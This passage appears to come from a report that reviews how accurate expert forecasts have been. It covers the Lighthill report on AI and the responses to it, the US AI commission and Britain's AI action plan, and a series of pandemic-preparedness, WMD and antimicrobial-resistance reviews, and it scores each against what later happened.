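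*What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), which draws on Lighthill's papers, found that he worked 39 whole days on the report and charged £12.60 a day. It also found that the council gave him a preliminary steer, so the report was less independent than it looked. Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, calls the steer quite strong and links it to the council's worries about the cost of American hardware.

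Lighthill sorted AI research into categories by its purpose:

- **A, advanced automation:** machines that replace people at a definite task, such as reading printed characters or working out a chemical's structure.
- **B, building robots:** machines or programs that imitate human abilities in a small artificial world, such as a chessboard or a table of coloured blocks.
- **C, computer-based studies of the central nervous system:** computer models that help psychologists and biologists to understand the brain.

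Lighthill found respectable work in category A (advanced automation) and category C (computer-based research on the central nervous system), though much less than researchers had promised. He thought category B (building robots), which was supposed to link the two, was failing, and without that link he doubted that AI was a single subject. A general-purpose program that solved problems as people do seemed to him "as remote as ever".

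His main technical reason was the combinatorial explosion, the extremely rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets bigger. Suppose a robot is rearranging blocks and can make any of three moves at each step. If it looks for a plan by trying everything, there are 3 plans of one move, 9 of two moves, 27 of three and 81 of four. With *b* choices at each of *d* steps, the total is:

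number of plans = *b*^*d*

Each extra move triples the number of possibilities, so a ten-move plan means searching 59,049 of them and a twenty-move plan about 3.5 billion. A computer a thousand times faster could look only about six moves further ahead.

Lighthill argued that a program for the everyday world needs so many facts that searching through their combinations becomes hopeless. A program looking for useful combinations of three facts has 120 to check if it knows ten facts, 161,700 if it knows a hundred, and about 166 million if it knows a thousand.

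Programs could shrink the search by using heuristics, rules of thumb that let them ignore unpromising options. If a heuristic removes one of the robot's three moves at every step, the twenty-move search falls from 3.5 billion plans to about a million. Lighthill agreed that this worked, but people had to supply the rules for one kind of problem at a time, so he thought the intelligence was theirs. The best chess programs played at the level of English county club players, and he gave most of the credit to the people who had devised the formula for judging positions.

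Lighthill also considered the strongest evidence against his view, a program by Terry Winograd at MIT that obeyed English instructions about a tabletop of blocks and answered questions about what it had done. He called Winograd's thesis exceptionally good but pointed out that a large computer with very sophisticated programming could only just hold a slow conversation about a few blocks. He expected a wider subject to bring back the combinatorial explosion.

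In his 1973 review of artificial intelligence, James Lighthill forecast that over the next 25 years advanced automation (his category A) would move closer to industry, and computer-based research on the central nervous system (category C) would move closer to biology. He expected work on robots, which he saw as a bridge between the two (category B), to lose prestige and then funding until the field split apart. He declined to speculate beyond the end of the century. The forecast is unusually easy to judge because it gives specific outcomes and an end date.

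### The replies

The council published the report with comments from four scientists. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, largely agreed with it. Christopher Longuet-Higgins worked at Edinburgh but also largely agreed, because he valued AI mainly for what it could show about the human mind. Donald Michie, who led Edinburgh's work on machine intelligence, defended his field and asked for better computers. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, argued that B should stand for basic research. He wrote that its purpose was to find out what mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour, and that it could be justified without A or C.

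John McCarthy of Stanford, who had named the field in the 1950s, made a similar objection in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*. He wrote that Lighthill's categories left out the field's main scientific activity, the study of information and problem-solving regardless of who or what solves the problem. He argued that a chess player has to look ahead whether it is made of neurons or transistors.

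McCarthy also replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and used "heuristic" to mean a way of reducing it. He rejected Lighthill's comparison of AI with automatic landing systems for aircraft, which worked very well with conventional engineering. Those systems had radio signals and a clear, straight runway, but he argued that a machine landing on an unmarked dirt strip, possibly with cows on it, would need AI.

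McCarthy was nearly as hard on his colleagues as Lighthill had been. He wrote that too many of them got a computer to do something new and published the result without explaining how the program worked. Others announced general theories of intelligence with target dates, which they missed. He judged the field "only moderately successful".

Neither Lighthill nor McCarthy forecast chess well. McCarthy thought master-level play would probably have to wait for programs that could recognise patterns on the board as people do, but in 1983 a machine called Belle reached master standard mainly by searching faster. McCarthy had also bet £250 that a program would be much better than an amateur by 1978. He lost the bet to David Levy, a chess master and one of the 51 people Lighthill consulted.

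### How long Lighthill's claims held

In *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990), Martin Lam, a former civil servant, checked the report claim by claim. He had noticed that British governments often ask an eminent expert for an opinion and hardly ever look back at it. On balance he found "probably more things right than wrong". The table gives some of his verdicts and extends the record to later years.

| What Lighthill wrote in 1972 | What happened | How long it held |
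|---|---|---|
| Useful machine translation had poor prospects | Several systems were on sale by 1990, and Lam judged that the field had beaten the forecast | Less than ten years |
| Chess masters beat programs easily | Belle reached master standard in 1983, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 | About ten years |
| Recognising handwriting was "completely out of reach" | Lam found this mainly true in 1990, but banks were reading handwritten cheques by machine later that decade | Over 20 years |
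| Machines could recognise speech only with a very small vocabulary | Lam knew of 2,000-word prototypes but no product for continuous speech, and general dictation software went on sale in 1997 | About 25 years |
| Learning programs did not suit computer chess at the time | DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself to beat the strongest conventional program in 2017 | About 45 years |
| Nobody would build a general system that learned and handled broad knowledge before 2000 | Nobody did | The whole period |

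Lighthill's broadest claim, that narrow programs full of specialist knowledge would do better than general ones, held up well over the 25 years he considered. Lam's best evidence was the rise of expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists. One, XCON, used 20,000 to 30,000 rules to configure computers for the manufacturer DEC. Lam also thought Lighthill had underestimated how much such knowledge could limit the combinatorial explosion.

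The record on the bigger questions looks different now. As of December 2026, a single general-purpose AI model can translate, transcribe speech, read handwriting and hold a conversation on almost any subject. Such models write most of the code at the leading AI companies and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved famous open problems in mathematics, although Lighthill had listed theorem-proving among AI's disappointments.

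Lighthill was right that a machine needs a great deal of knowledge about its subject, but he assumed that people would have to put it in. Modern systems learn it from enormous quantities of text and other data. Learning also made the combinatorial explosion easier to handle. AlphaGo, which beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, still searched through possible moves, but it had learned which ones were worth considering and could skip most of them.

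The methods behind these systems came partly from a line of work that Lighthill had viewed favorably. He saw a place in category C for theorists who studied networks of artificial neurons, but as contributors to psychology. By 1990, according to Lam, engineers had begun to borrow the idea for pattern recognition. Artificial neural networks now run most of the applications in category A, so an idea from brain research crossed over into automation, although Lighthill had expected the two fields to drift apart.

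Lighthill's accuracy depends on when his forecasts are judged. Up to 2000, he was right about the main direction but misjudged the speed of several developments, nearly always by being too pessimistic. After 2000 he was wrong about the direction, though he had refused to forecast that far. But a research council's decisions have consequences beyond 25 years. Someone who knew in 1972 that general-purpose AI was fifty years away might reasonably have kept funding a little basic work on it.

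Lam's own 1990 essay shows how quickly such judgements become outdated. He wrote that few people would still hold the extreme view that AI was destined to surpass human capability, but seven years later a computer beat the world chess champion.

### What the report did, and what it was for

Bushell writes that funding for basic AI research in Britain quickly disappeared after the Lighthill report. The Chilton computing archive's online version of the Lighthill volume describes a massive loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade. The recovery came in 1982, when the council accepted a plan for new work on knowledge-based systems. That work became part of the Alvey Programme, Britain's response to a large Japanese computing project.

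Lam offers a convincing account of how the Lighthill report had so much influence. He was called for jury service while he sat on an official research board, and in both groups he saw that sensible people who did not know what to think were grateful to any member who expressed a strong opinion. He thought that most of the people the report influenced had never read it and knew it only as a report against AI.

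As with von Kármán's forecasts for the air force, Lighthill's prediction that category B would lose its funding was partly self-fulfilling in Britain, where his report helped to remove it. But he was forecasting for the whole world, and the council had no control over American or Japanese budgets. General-purpose robots and problem-solvers made slow progress in those countries too, so his influence alone does not explain why he was right.

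Agar reads the report as an expression of Lighthill's views on research rather than as a forecast. Throughout his career, Agar argues, Lighthill believed that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. He had directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, and he once held back a paper for 16 months to rewrite it so that engine designers could understand it. Category B had no practical user, so it was the kind of research he distrusted in any field. If Agar is right, the attack on B reflects Lighthill's idea of good science more than what he had learned in two months of studying AI.

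Agar also found that Michie had drawn a very similar map of the field for the council in 1964, with a question mark on the bridge in the middle. Lighthill may have taken his categories, directly or indirectly, from Michie, whose work he used them to condemn. Lighthill never changed his mind. In 1982 he told the council that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, and in 1986 he told an interviewer that the field had developed "very much as I forecast".

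### The American commission on AI, 2018–21

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in a defence act of August 2018. The *Preface* to its final report lists what the act told the commission to examine, including competitiveness, research, the workforce and military risks. The list ends with "the future evolution of AI", so forecasting was within the commission's remit.

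NSCAI's *Final Report* names 15 commissioners nominated by Congress and the executive branch. VentureBeat notes that the chair was Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive. The vice-chair, Robert Work, had been deputy defence secretary. Four others held senior posts at companies that sold cloud computing to the government: Safra Catz led Oracle, Andy Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Andrew Moore led AI at Google's cloud division. Chris Darby ran In-Q-Tel, an investment fund that serves American intelligence agencies, and Gilman Louie had founded it. The other seven came mostly from universities, research institutes and government.

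These members knew the technology well and stood to gain from some of the advice, which called for heavy public spending on AI and computing. In December 2022 the Pentagon split a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. They were the obvious bidders, and there is no sign that the commission influenced the award, but the overlap is relevant when reading its report. NSCAI also describes openness as one of its guiding principles, but does not mention that a privacy group had to sue before a federal judge ruled that freedom-of-information and open-meetings laws applied to it.

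The commission started work in spring 2019 and, to keep up with its subject, published two interim reports and several shorter papers before its final report in March 2021. It compared assessing AI at a single moment to catching lightning in a bottle, which is an argument for assessing it repeatedly. The commission was temporary, but the International AI Safety Report now provides repeated assessments.

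#### What it said about language models

OpenAI described GPT-3, a model that could write fluent prose on request, in May 2020, ten months before NSCAI published its final report. *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter of the report, cites the GPT-3 paper and says that few people five years earlier would have predicted systems whose writing was "almost indistinguishable from human prose". The chapter uses this to show that forecasting AI is difficult, but says little about what such systems might lead to.

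NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), from two months earlier, is more revealing. It lists human-like text in a table of current uses, alongside livestock monitoring and traffic lights. The table says that new systems can answer questions and write computer code from a description. The draft also says that breakthroughs towards more general AI, which could carry skills from one task to another, are "decades away and in no way guaranteed".

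ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, less than two years later. By December 2026, general-purpose models were doing paid work in most professions that involve a computer. People still argue about whether to call this general intelligence, but "decades away" was a bad estimate on any reasonable reading. The commission underestimated how fast AI would progress, as did most people whose forecasts were later scored.

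The commission also misjudged the direction of AI research. It expected the next decade to centre on putting existing knowledge into systems, combining different kinds of AI and learning from less data. The biggest advances came instead from training larger models on more data with more computing power. Researchers at OpenAI had shown in January 2020 that language models improved steadily and measurably as all three increased, so the commission could have extrapolated that trend. Four of its commissioners came from companies with the means to do so.

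The report did much better on the larger strategic questions. Schmidt and Work, in their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, warned that Americans had not grasped how profoundly AI would affect the economy, security and welfare. The report also predicted that AI would speed up cyberattacks and disinformation, and it identified the supply of advanced chips as a weakness.

Schmidt then set up the Special Competitive Studies Project to continue the commission's work. In 2023 it published a report on generative AI. Moore co-chaired the task force behind it, which brought in several of the companies building the most advanced models, and Schmidt and Work were advisers. The staff used ChatGPT and two rival chatbots to find research, suggest text and test their arguments. So about two and a half years after the commission's report, people from the commission needed a second one on a technology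 that the first had mentioned in passing.

#### How much became law

Congress adopted some of the commission's early proposals in the defence act for 2021, before the final report came out. According to FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast*, the central message of the report's more than 700 pages was that the government had to start using AI quickly. The *Joint Written Testimony* of Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) set out the main proposals for Congress that March.

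| Proposal in March 2021 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Public money for American chip factories | Congress provided about $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies in 2022 |
| Tighter export controls on chip-making equipment | The Commerce Department imposed them on China in October 2022 |
| A national research infrastructure for AI | The National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024 |
| A new National Technology Foundation | The National Science Foundation set up a technology directorate instead |
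| $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research by 2026 | Spending stayed in the low billions |
| A technology council under the vice-president | No such council |
| A Digital Service Academy to train government technologists | No such academy |

The commission's work was only one reason that some of its proposals succeeded. Chip subsidies already had powerful supporters in Congress, and a worldwide chip shortage in 2021 did more to win votes than any report. The research target was ambitious because it required funding to double every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026.

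Press accounts have credited the commission with as many as 190 laws. This must be a count of individual provisions, most of them clauses in the annual defence acts, because the Congress that sat in 2021 and 2022 passed only 362 public laws on all subjects. Since one provision may create an agency and another may only require an official to write a report, the count does not measure how much of the commission's strategy the country followed. It is evidence that the commission's staff were good at drafting legislation and getting it adopted. The commission made adoption easier by publishing draft legal text with its recommendations.

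### Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan, 2025

In July 2024 the new Labour government asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor who also chaired a public research agency, how Britain could use AI to improve growth and public services. The review had a single author, as is usual in Britain, and Clifford was an AI enthusiast. His *AI Opportunities Action Plan* made 50 recommendations in January 2025, and the government said the same day that it would take all of them forward. Clifford became the prime minister's adviser on AI.

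Clifford's plan contains much less forecasting than Lighthill's report. Clifford took it as given that AI was improving extremely fast and considered what Britain should do if that continued. It has continued for nearly two years, but most informed people shared this assumption in January 2025, so it shows little foresight on his part. The plan's call for a twentyfold increase in publicly controlled computing power by 2030 is a harder test. If researchers need far more than that by then, Clifford will have misjudged the speed of change, and if they can buy it cheaply elsewhere, he will have misjudged its direction.

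The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan has visibly influenced policy. Within a year the government had named several "AI growth zones", where it promised data centres quicker planning approval and access to power, and had opened a large new supercomputer in Bristol. In January 2026 it reported that it had met 38 of the plan's 50 actions. That is fast for any review, but the government was assessing its own progress, and the actions differ greatly in size. One was to publish a long-term plan for computing infrastructure, which ministers did in July 2025, but building what that plan describes will take until at least 2030.

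## Case studies: reviews of pandemics and other health threats

From 2011 onwards, one panel after another warned governments that a severe pandemic could come at any time and that they were not ready for it. Covid-19 proved the panels right, but by then governments had followed only a small part of their advice. Lighthill, by contrast, greatly influenced British science with a forecast that eventually failed. The pandemic panels were less accurate about details that matter for preparation, such as what kind of virus to plan for and how quickly anyone could make a vaccine.

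### The swine flu review, 2011

In April 2009 a new influenza virus, soon called swine flu, began to spread from Mexico. It was the first serious test of the International Health Regulations, a treaty that requires almost every country to watch for dangerous outbreaks and report them to the World Health Organization (WHO). The next year WHO appointed a committee of outside experts, chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg, to review both the treaty and WHO's own performance. WHO published the committee's report, *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies*, in 2011.

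The 2009 pandemic had turned out to be mild, and critics accused WHO of exaggerating it to enrich vaccine companies. The committee found no evidence of commercial influence, but found that some expectations had been far too high. In August 2009 the US president's science advisers had published a scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, the midpoint of which was about five times the later estimate of roughly 12,000. The committee argued that critics should judge such decisions only by what people knew at the time, which also guards against hindsight bias. Early evidence had been alarming, with 41% of critically ill patients dying in one study of Mexican hospitals.

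Planners had also spent years preparing mainly for H5N1 bird flu, which killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from one person to another. They therefore expected a very deadly virus that they might be able to contain at its source. Swine flu reached several countries within days, so containment was never feasible, and most patients did not need hospital treatment.

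The committee warned that the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009 were too few to show a trend towards milder ones. Despite the mild outcome in 2009, it called the world "ill-prepared" for a severe pandemic, which would put tens of millions of people at risk of dying, and said that nobody could predict when or where the next one would start or how severe it would be. Its evidence included a WHO questionnaire answered by 128 countries, of which 58% had a plan for building the capacities the treaty required and only about 10% had finished building them. Countries that broke the treaty faced no penalty.

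### The panels after Ebola

The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 killed more than 11,000 people and led to another round of reviews. The United Nations Secretary-General appointed a panel under Jakaya Kikwete, then president of Tanzania. The panel concluded in 2016 that future epidemics could be far worse than Ebola.

The Commission on a Global Health Risk Framework for the Future proposed spending an extra $4.5 billion a year on preparation and estimated that pandemics could cause losses "in excess of $6 trillion" over the century. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19*, a 2021 review of the response to the disease, reports an expected loss of $10 trillion in output by the end of that year. By that estimate, a single pandemic exceeded the commission's minimum for the century in about two years. The commission's figure was not strictly wrong,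 because it was a minimum, but it greatly understated the case for spending more on preparation.

The Ebola reviews led to some changes. WHO set up an emergencies programme in 2016. In 2017 several governments and foundations launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which pays for vaccine research. The World Bank created a Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which was supposed to send money to poor countries early in an outbreak.

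Kikwete's panel had also wanted the UN General Assembly to create a high-level council on health crises. *Resetting international systems for pandemic preparedness and response* (Singh, Bartos and colleagues, 2021) says the council was not created because people thought it would weaken WHO. Instead, a 15-member Global Preparedness Monitoring Board began work in May 2018. The heads of WHO and the World Bank appointed its members, although the board's job included judging both organisations.

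### The warning of September 2019

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board published its first annual report, *A World at Risk*, in 2019, about three months before doctors in Wuhan noticed a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases. The report describes "a very real threat" of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that would kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy, and states that "the world is not prepared."

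The board took its numbers from the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed as many as 50 million people, or 2.8% of the world's population. The same share of the 2019 population would be about 215 million, so the board assumed a similar virus would now kill a much smaller proportion of people. The economic figure came from a World Bank estimate of $3 trillion.

Covid-19 was less deadly than this scenario but much more expensive. Countries had reported more than 7 million deaths by March 2024, and the true number is probably two to four times higher. The $10 trillion loss was more than three times the World Bank's figure, probably because few people before 2020 expected governments to close schools and businesses and order whole populations to stay at home for months. The board presented the scenario as a possibility rather than a forecast, so neither difference is strictly an error. But a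 finance minister who relied on it would have prepared for more deaths and a smaller economic loss than occurred.

The board accurately described the state of preparation. It reviewed the recommendations that panels had made since 2009 and found that governments had implemented many of them badly or not at all. Only a third of countries had the capacities that the treaty required, and no country had fully paid for its national plan. The board blamed a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments spend money during an outbreak and forget about the subject afterwards.

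The most precise warning came in a background report the board commissioned from Johns Hopkins University. Nuzzo, Mullen and colleagues (2019) examined dozens of earlier high-level reviews and found that few, if any, had considered dangerous respiratory viruses other than influenza. They warned that a virus with a short incubation period that spread from people without symptoms would leave very little time to stop it. Screening and isolation had worked against SARS, a coronavirus disease that caused an epidemic in 2003, because people with it did not usually infect others until several days after they fell ill, but the virus that causes Covid-19 did spread from people without symptoms. Nuzzo and colleagues also advised countries to plan for shortages of basic medical supplies, and in the spring of 2020 hospitals in many countries ran short of masks and gowns.

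Specialists criticised the board's report at the time. In *Experts detail global pandemic readiness gaps, offer steps*, a news article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, Ali Khan, a public health dean, said the report's main message was not new. Michael Osterholm, the centre's director, praised the report but wanted clear targets for government investment. He was particularly worried that a pandemic would interrupt the supply of essential drugs, many of whose ingredients came from China.

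The board set deadlines for its seven recommendations, which included a UN exercise, due by September 2020, to simulate the deliberate release of a deadly respiratory virus. By then Covid-19 had killed about a million people.

### What had happened to earlier advice

In 2020 WHO's member states asked for an independent review of the response to Covid-19. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led the resulting Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. Its staff compared earlier reviews in a background paper, *Building on the Past* (2021). The paper's contents page lists 16 reports, but a table at the end lists 14 because it omits two groups organised with *The Lancet*, a medical journal.

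The same gaps appeared in nearly all the reports. WHO had too little money and authority, many countries had not done what the treaty required, and nobody coordinated the different international bodies well. The table lists some of the panels' proposals and what had happened to them.

| Proposal | Made by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A WHO emergency fund of at least $100 million | Swine flu committee, 2011 | Countries set it up in 2015, but it had not reached the target before Covid-19 |
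| A centre for emergencies within WHO | WHO's Ebola panel, 2015 | WHO set up its emergencies programme in 2016 |
| An intermediate alarm, below a full international emergency | WHO's Ebola panel, 2015 | Countries did not agree to it, and in 2024 they added a higher level instead |
| At least $1 billion a year for research on neglected diseases | Kikwete's panel, 2016 | CEPI had raised $750 million in total by June 2019 |
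| Full compliance with the treaty by 2020 | Kikwete's panel, 2016 | A third of countries had the required capacities in 2018 |
| Rapid opening of the World Bank's pandemic facility | Kikwete's panel, 2016 | It opened in 2017 and paid out on Covid-19 about three months after WHO declared an emergency |

Even the proposals that governments adopted often produced less than the panels had wanted. The World Bank facility eventually divided about $196 million among 64 of the poorest countries, or roughly $3 million each.

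The panel's staff concluded that governments had fully implemented only a minor part of the advice. This is a judgement rather than a count, and it is hard to convert into a rate. About half of the recommendations, such as "strengthening WHO", were too general to check. About a third of the panels had either reported since 2019 or published only interim findings, so governments had had little time to act. The staff also had a reason to stress past failure, since the panel was about to propose a large package of reforms.

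Their explanation of why some proposals were adopted is more useful. These proposals came soon after a crisis, while political leaders were paying attention and money was available, and they did not require long negotiations. These conditions favoured new funds and programmes over changes to the treaty, whose last revision had taken about a decade.

Before 2020, several systems scored countries on how ready they were for a pandemic. One of them, the Global Health Security Index, ranked the United States first. The Independent Panel compared the scores with deaths from Covid-19 and found that none of the rankings predicted how well countries did. It thought the scores gave too little weight to political leadership and public trust. If so, the earlier panels foresaw the danger but partly misunderstood what would protect people from it.

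That conclusion relied on the deaths each country reported in the first 50 days, and countries with weak health systems missed many deaths. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, including Nuzzo, who had helped create the index, used estimates of excess deaths and adjusted for age. They found that countries with higher scores had done better after all. The United States remained a clear exception.

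The Independent Panel's own advice fared much like that of its predecessors. WHO's member states adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but they left its most contentious part, on sharing viruses and vaccines, for later negotiation. They have not created the council of national leaders that the panel proposed, a new version of Kikwete's idea.

### Britain's plan for influenza

Britain had prepared for a pandemic, but of a different disease from Covid-19. Boris Johnson announced a public inquiry in May 2021, and Baroness Hallett, a retired judge, became its chair that December. *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Many people in Britain and abroad had thought the country was one of the best prepared in the world.

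The government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. Hallett found that officials virtually abandoned it as soon as Covid-19 arrived. It did not adequately address how to prevent a virus from spreading or the social and economic harm a response could cause. The country also had no test-and-trace system that it could expand quickly. Hallett blamed advisers for "groupthink" and ministers for not challenging their advice.

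The Covid-19 pandemic was a good example of an "unexpected known". British planners knew that diseases other than influenza could cause outbreaks, but they did not expect one to be so deadly. In 2016 officials rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease, and discussed quarantine. The government's 2017 National Risk Register, a public list of emergencies that might hit the country, listed "emerging infectious diseases" separately from influenza. It suggested that an outbreak of such a disease might cause up to 100 deaths, compared with 20,000 to 750,000 for pandemic influenza. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

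Hallett had the benefit of hindsight, but British planners were not unusual in preparing too narrowly. In 2011, the swine flu committee had described the same mistake by planners who had expected bird flu, and Nuzzo and colleagues found similarly narrow planning almost everywhere. But Singh and colleagues point out that countries that had recently suffered serious epidemics had included the threat in their wider planning. British planners could have learned from these countries. South Korea, for example, had changed its laws on testing and contact tracing after an outbreak of MERS in 2015.

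Hallett made ten recommendations, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* records that she published an update in January 2025 after receiving the governments' replies. The UK government accepted most of the recommendations, some only in principle. It promised a national pandemic exercise and ran it in autumn 2025 as Exercise Pegasus. By the end of that year it had not created the independent statutory body she wanted to advise on preparedness. The inquiry's hearings on other subjects continued until March 2026, according to its *Resilience and preparedness (Module 1) Report* (2024).

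### How fast a vaccine could come

Vaccine technology changed more than any other technology used in the response. Osterholm said in September 2019 that pandemic plans assumed a vaccine would be available six months after a pandemic began. That assumption was based on influenza, for which manufacturers adapt an existing vaccine to each new strain. In 2009 the first doses arrived in roughly that time, but there was too little vaccine even for the second wave of illness.

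Developers usually needed about ten years to make a vaccine against a new kind of virus, and the fastest success, against mumps in the 1960s, had taken four. The reviews gave little reason to expect faster development. The 2011 committee wrote that the main production method for influenza vaccines had changed little in 60 years, and the board wrote in 2019 that the method was almost the same as in the 1960s.

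Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020. The first volunteer received an experimental vaccine 65 days later, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, 326 days after the sequence was published. This was nearly twice the six months planned for an influenza vaccine, but about a quarter of the previous record for a new disease.

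The best of the reviews identified the right technology but did not estimate how fast it would advance. Nuzzo and colleagues described vaccines made from RNA and DNA, which give the body's cells instructions for making part of the virus, as "highly promising" and potentially quick to develop. They noted that regulators had not yet licensed one and recommended funding several approaches, because nobody could tell which would succeed. This advice did not depend on an estimate of speed, because a government that funds several methods does not need to know which will arrive first.

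The reviews were also right about problems with distribution, which technology did not solve. The 2011 committee described long delays in sending donated swine flu vaccine to poorer countries and called for agreements in advance. Singh and colleagues describe vaccine development as the most successful part of the Covid-19 response, but say that nobody had settled beforehand how to share the doses. When the Independent Panel reported in May 2021, fewer than 1% of people in the poorest countries had received a dose.

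#### The 100 Days Mission

CEPI now aims to have a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of scientists recognising a new pandemic threat. The G7 endorsed the goal in 2021. The world had recorded more than 70 million Covid-19 cases and 1.6 million deaths before the first vaccine was authorised (CEPI, 2022). On day 100 (20 April 2020), the totals were about 2.3 million confirmed cases and 160,000 deaths.

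The comparison shows how much time matters, but it exaggerates what a vaccine could have done. By 20 April the virus was in nearly every country, and it takes months to make and deliver billions of doses. A vaccine authorised that day would have come too late for the first wave in Europe and New York.

The goal also depends on several assumptions. CEPI's *Developing pandemic-busting vaccines in 100 days* says that it will require rapid prototypes, shorter versions of the steps that developers took for Covid-19, and large investments, many of which will not pay off. These are the main difficulties:

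- **Earlier research.** Covid-19 vaccines came quickly partly because scientists had spent years studying the related viruses behind SARS and MERS. A virus from an unfamiliar family would give them less to build on.
- **Testing.** The large trial of the Pfizer vaccine took 105 days to produce its first results, which is longer than the whole schedule. Regulators would probably have to authorise a vaccine on more limited evidence.
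- **Money.** Governments have to keep paying between pandemics, and the panels have documented how rarely they do. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects on RNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million.

The mission is a target, so it cannot be proved wrong as a forecast until another pandemic comes, but its planners have stated a number that people can check.

### Warnings with a date or a number

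The US Congress created the Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism, led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent. In 2008 the commission concluded that, unless the world acted urgently, terrorists would "more likely than not" use such a weapon somewhere by the end of 2013. It thought a biological attack more likely than a nuclear one.

No such attack took place. Somebody mailed letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and a senator in April 2013, but nobody died. The Syrian army killed hundreds of people with sarin that August, but that was an attack by a government in a civil war. American prosecutors charged the surviving Boston Marathon bomber with using a weapon of mass destruction, but US law counts ordinary bombs as such weapons. The commission clearly meant something worse, so its warning was a false alarm.

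How much this counts against the commission depends on what it meant by "more likely than not". Suppose it put the chance of an attack at 60% and a sceptic put it at 5%. Five years without an attack would then have a 40% chance on the commission's estimate and a 95% chance on the sceptic's. The outcome was therefore about 2.4 times as likely on the sceptic's estimate, which is real evidence against the commission's, but a single forecast is not conclusive.

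The commission could also have argued that governments had acted in time, but in January 2010 its own members graded how well the US government had followed their advice and gave it an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. If the government had failed to prepare and no attack followed, the danger was probably smaller than the commission had thought.

#### Deaths from drug-resistant infections

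In 2014 David Cameron commissioned the economist Jim O'Neill to lead a review of antimicrobial resistance, the process by which bacteria and other microbes stop responding to drugs. That December O'Neill estimated that resistant infections were killing at least 700,000 people a year and could kill 10 million a year by 2050 if governments did nothing.

The best available check is a study that a large international team published in *The Lancet* in September 2024. The team separated deaths caused by antimicrobial resistance from deaths in which a resistant infection played some part.

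| Deaths a year | 2021 (estimate) | 2050 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by resistance | 1.14 million | 1.91 million |
| Involving a resistant infection | 4.71 million | 8.22 million |

O'Neill's 10 million was for deaths caused by resistance, so it is about five times the newer forecast. Its defenders sometimes cite the 8.22 million, which is much closer, but many of those patients would have died even if the drugs had worked. The comparison is not exact, because O'Neill included resistant malaria and HIV, while the *Lancet* team counted only bacteria. The newer number is also a forecast, although it rests on far more data.

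O'Neill's projection also looks more accurate than it was when compared with the estimate for 2021, because two errors cancelled out. Steady growth from 700,000 deaths in 2014 to 10 million in 2050 would be about 7.7% a year, which gives 1.2 million in 2021, close to the *Lancet* team's 1.14 million. But the team estimated that resistance was already causing 1.06 million deaths in 1990, so O'Neill had started too low and then assumed growth that was too fast.

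The review was still influential. World leaders discussed resistance at the United Nations in 2016, and in 2024 they agreed to cut deaths involving resistant bacteria by 10% by 2030. Britain began paying companies a fixed annual fee for new antibiotics, so that they would earn money even if doctors used the drugs sparingly. Politicians repeated the forecast of 10 million deaths a year by 2050, though a million deaths a year would probably justify these measures without it.

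### Warnings without a date

The forecasts by Graham, Talent and O'Neill can be proved wrong because they name a year. The board's September 2019 warning named no year, so it could hardly have been proved wrong. It would have looked just as accurate if Covid-19 had arrived in 2035, and if no pandemic had come by then, the board could have said that the danger remained.

History alone makes such warnings nearly certain to come true. There were four influenza pandemics in the century before 2019, or about 4% a year. If they strike at random, the chance of at least one within *n* years is:

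chance = 1 − 0.96^*n*

A 4% annual chance of a pandemic gives a 34% chance of at least one over ten years, 64% over 25 years and 87% over 50. Someone who knew nothing about viruses could have issued the board's warning from these figures. To show foresight about timing, the board would have had to say that the annual chance was now well above 4%. It said that the risk was growing, but not by how much. Hallett's warning that the next pandemic is a question of "when" and not "if", and likely in the "near to medium future", has the same weakness.

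Defenders of such warnings usually reply that the warnings are meant to make governments prepare, which does not require a date. When the board reported, WHO head Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus said that leaders had to "fix the roof before the rain comes", as quoted in the National Academy of Medicine's *World at risk from deadly pandemics*. The Global Health Risk Framework commission's figures support his argument and do not depend on when a pandemic will come. Its estimate of $6 trillion in losses over the century averages $60 billion a year, so spending $4.5 billion a year would be worthwhile if it prevented only 7.5% of the losses.

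The reply is a good defence of the spending, but it does not make the warning a successful forecast. It also gives ministers little help in choosing between dangers, because experts on earthquakes, cyberattacks and solar storms can all say that a disaster is a matter of time. Details about the event itself are more useful to ministers, and they can be checked even without a date. Nuzzo and colleagues said that a virus other than influenza might spread before people felt ill and that hospitals might run out of basic supplies. A health ministry could use these details to decide what to buy and rehearse.

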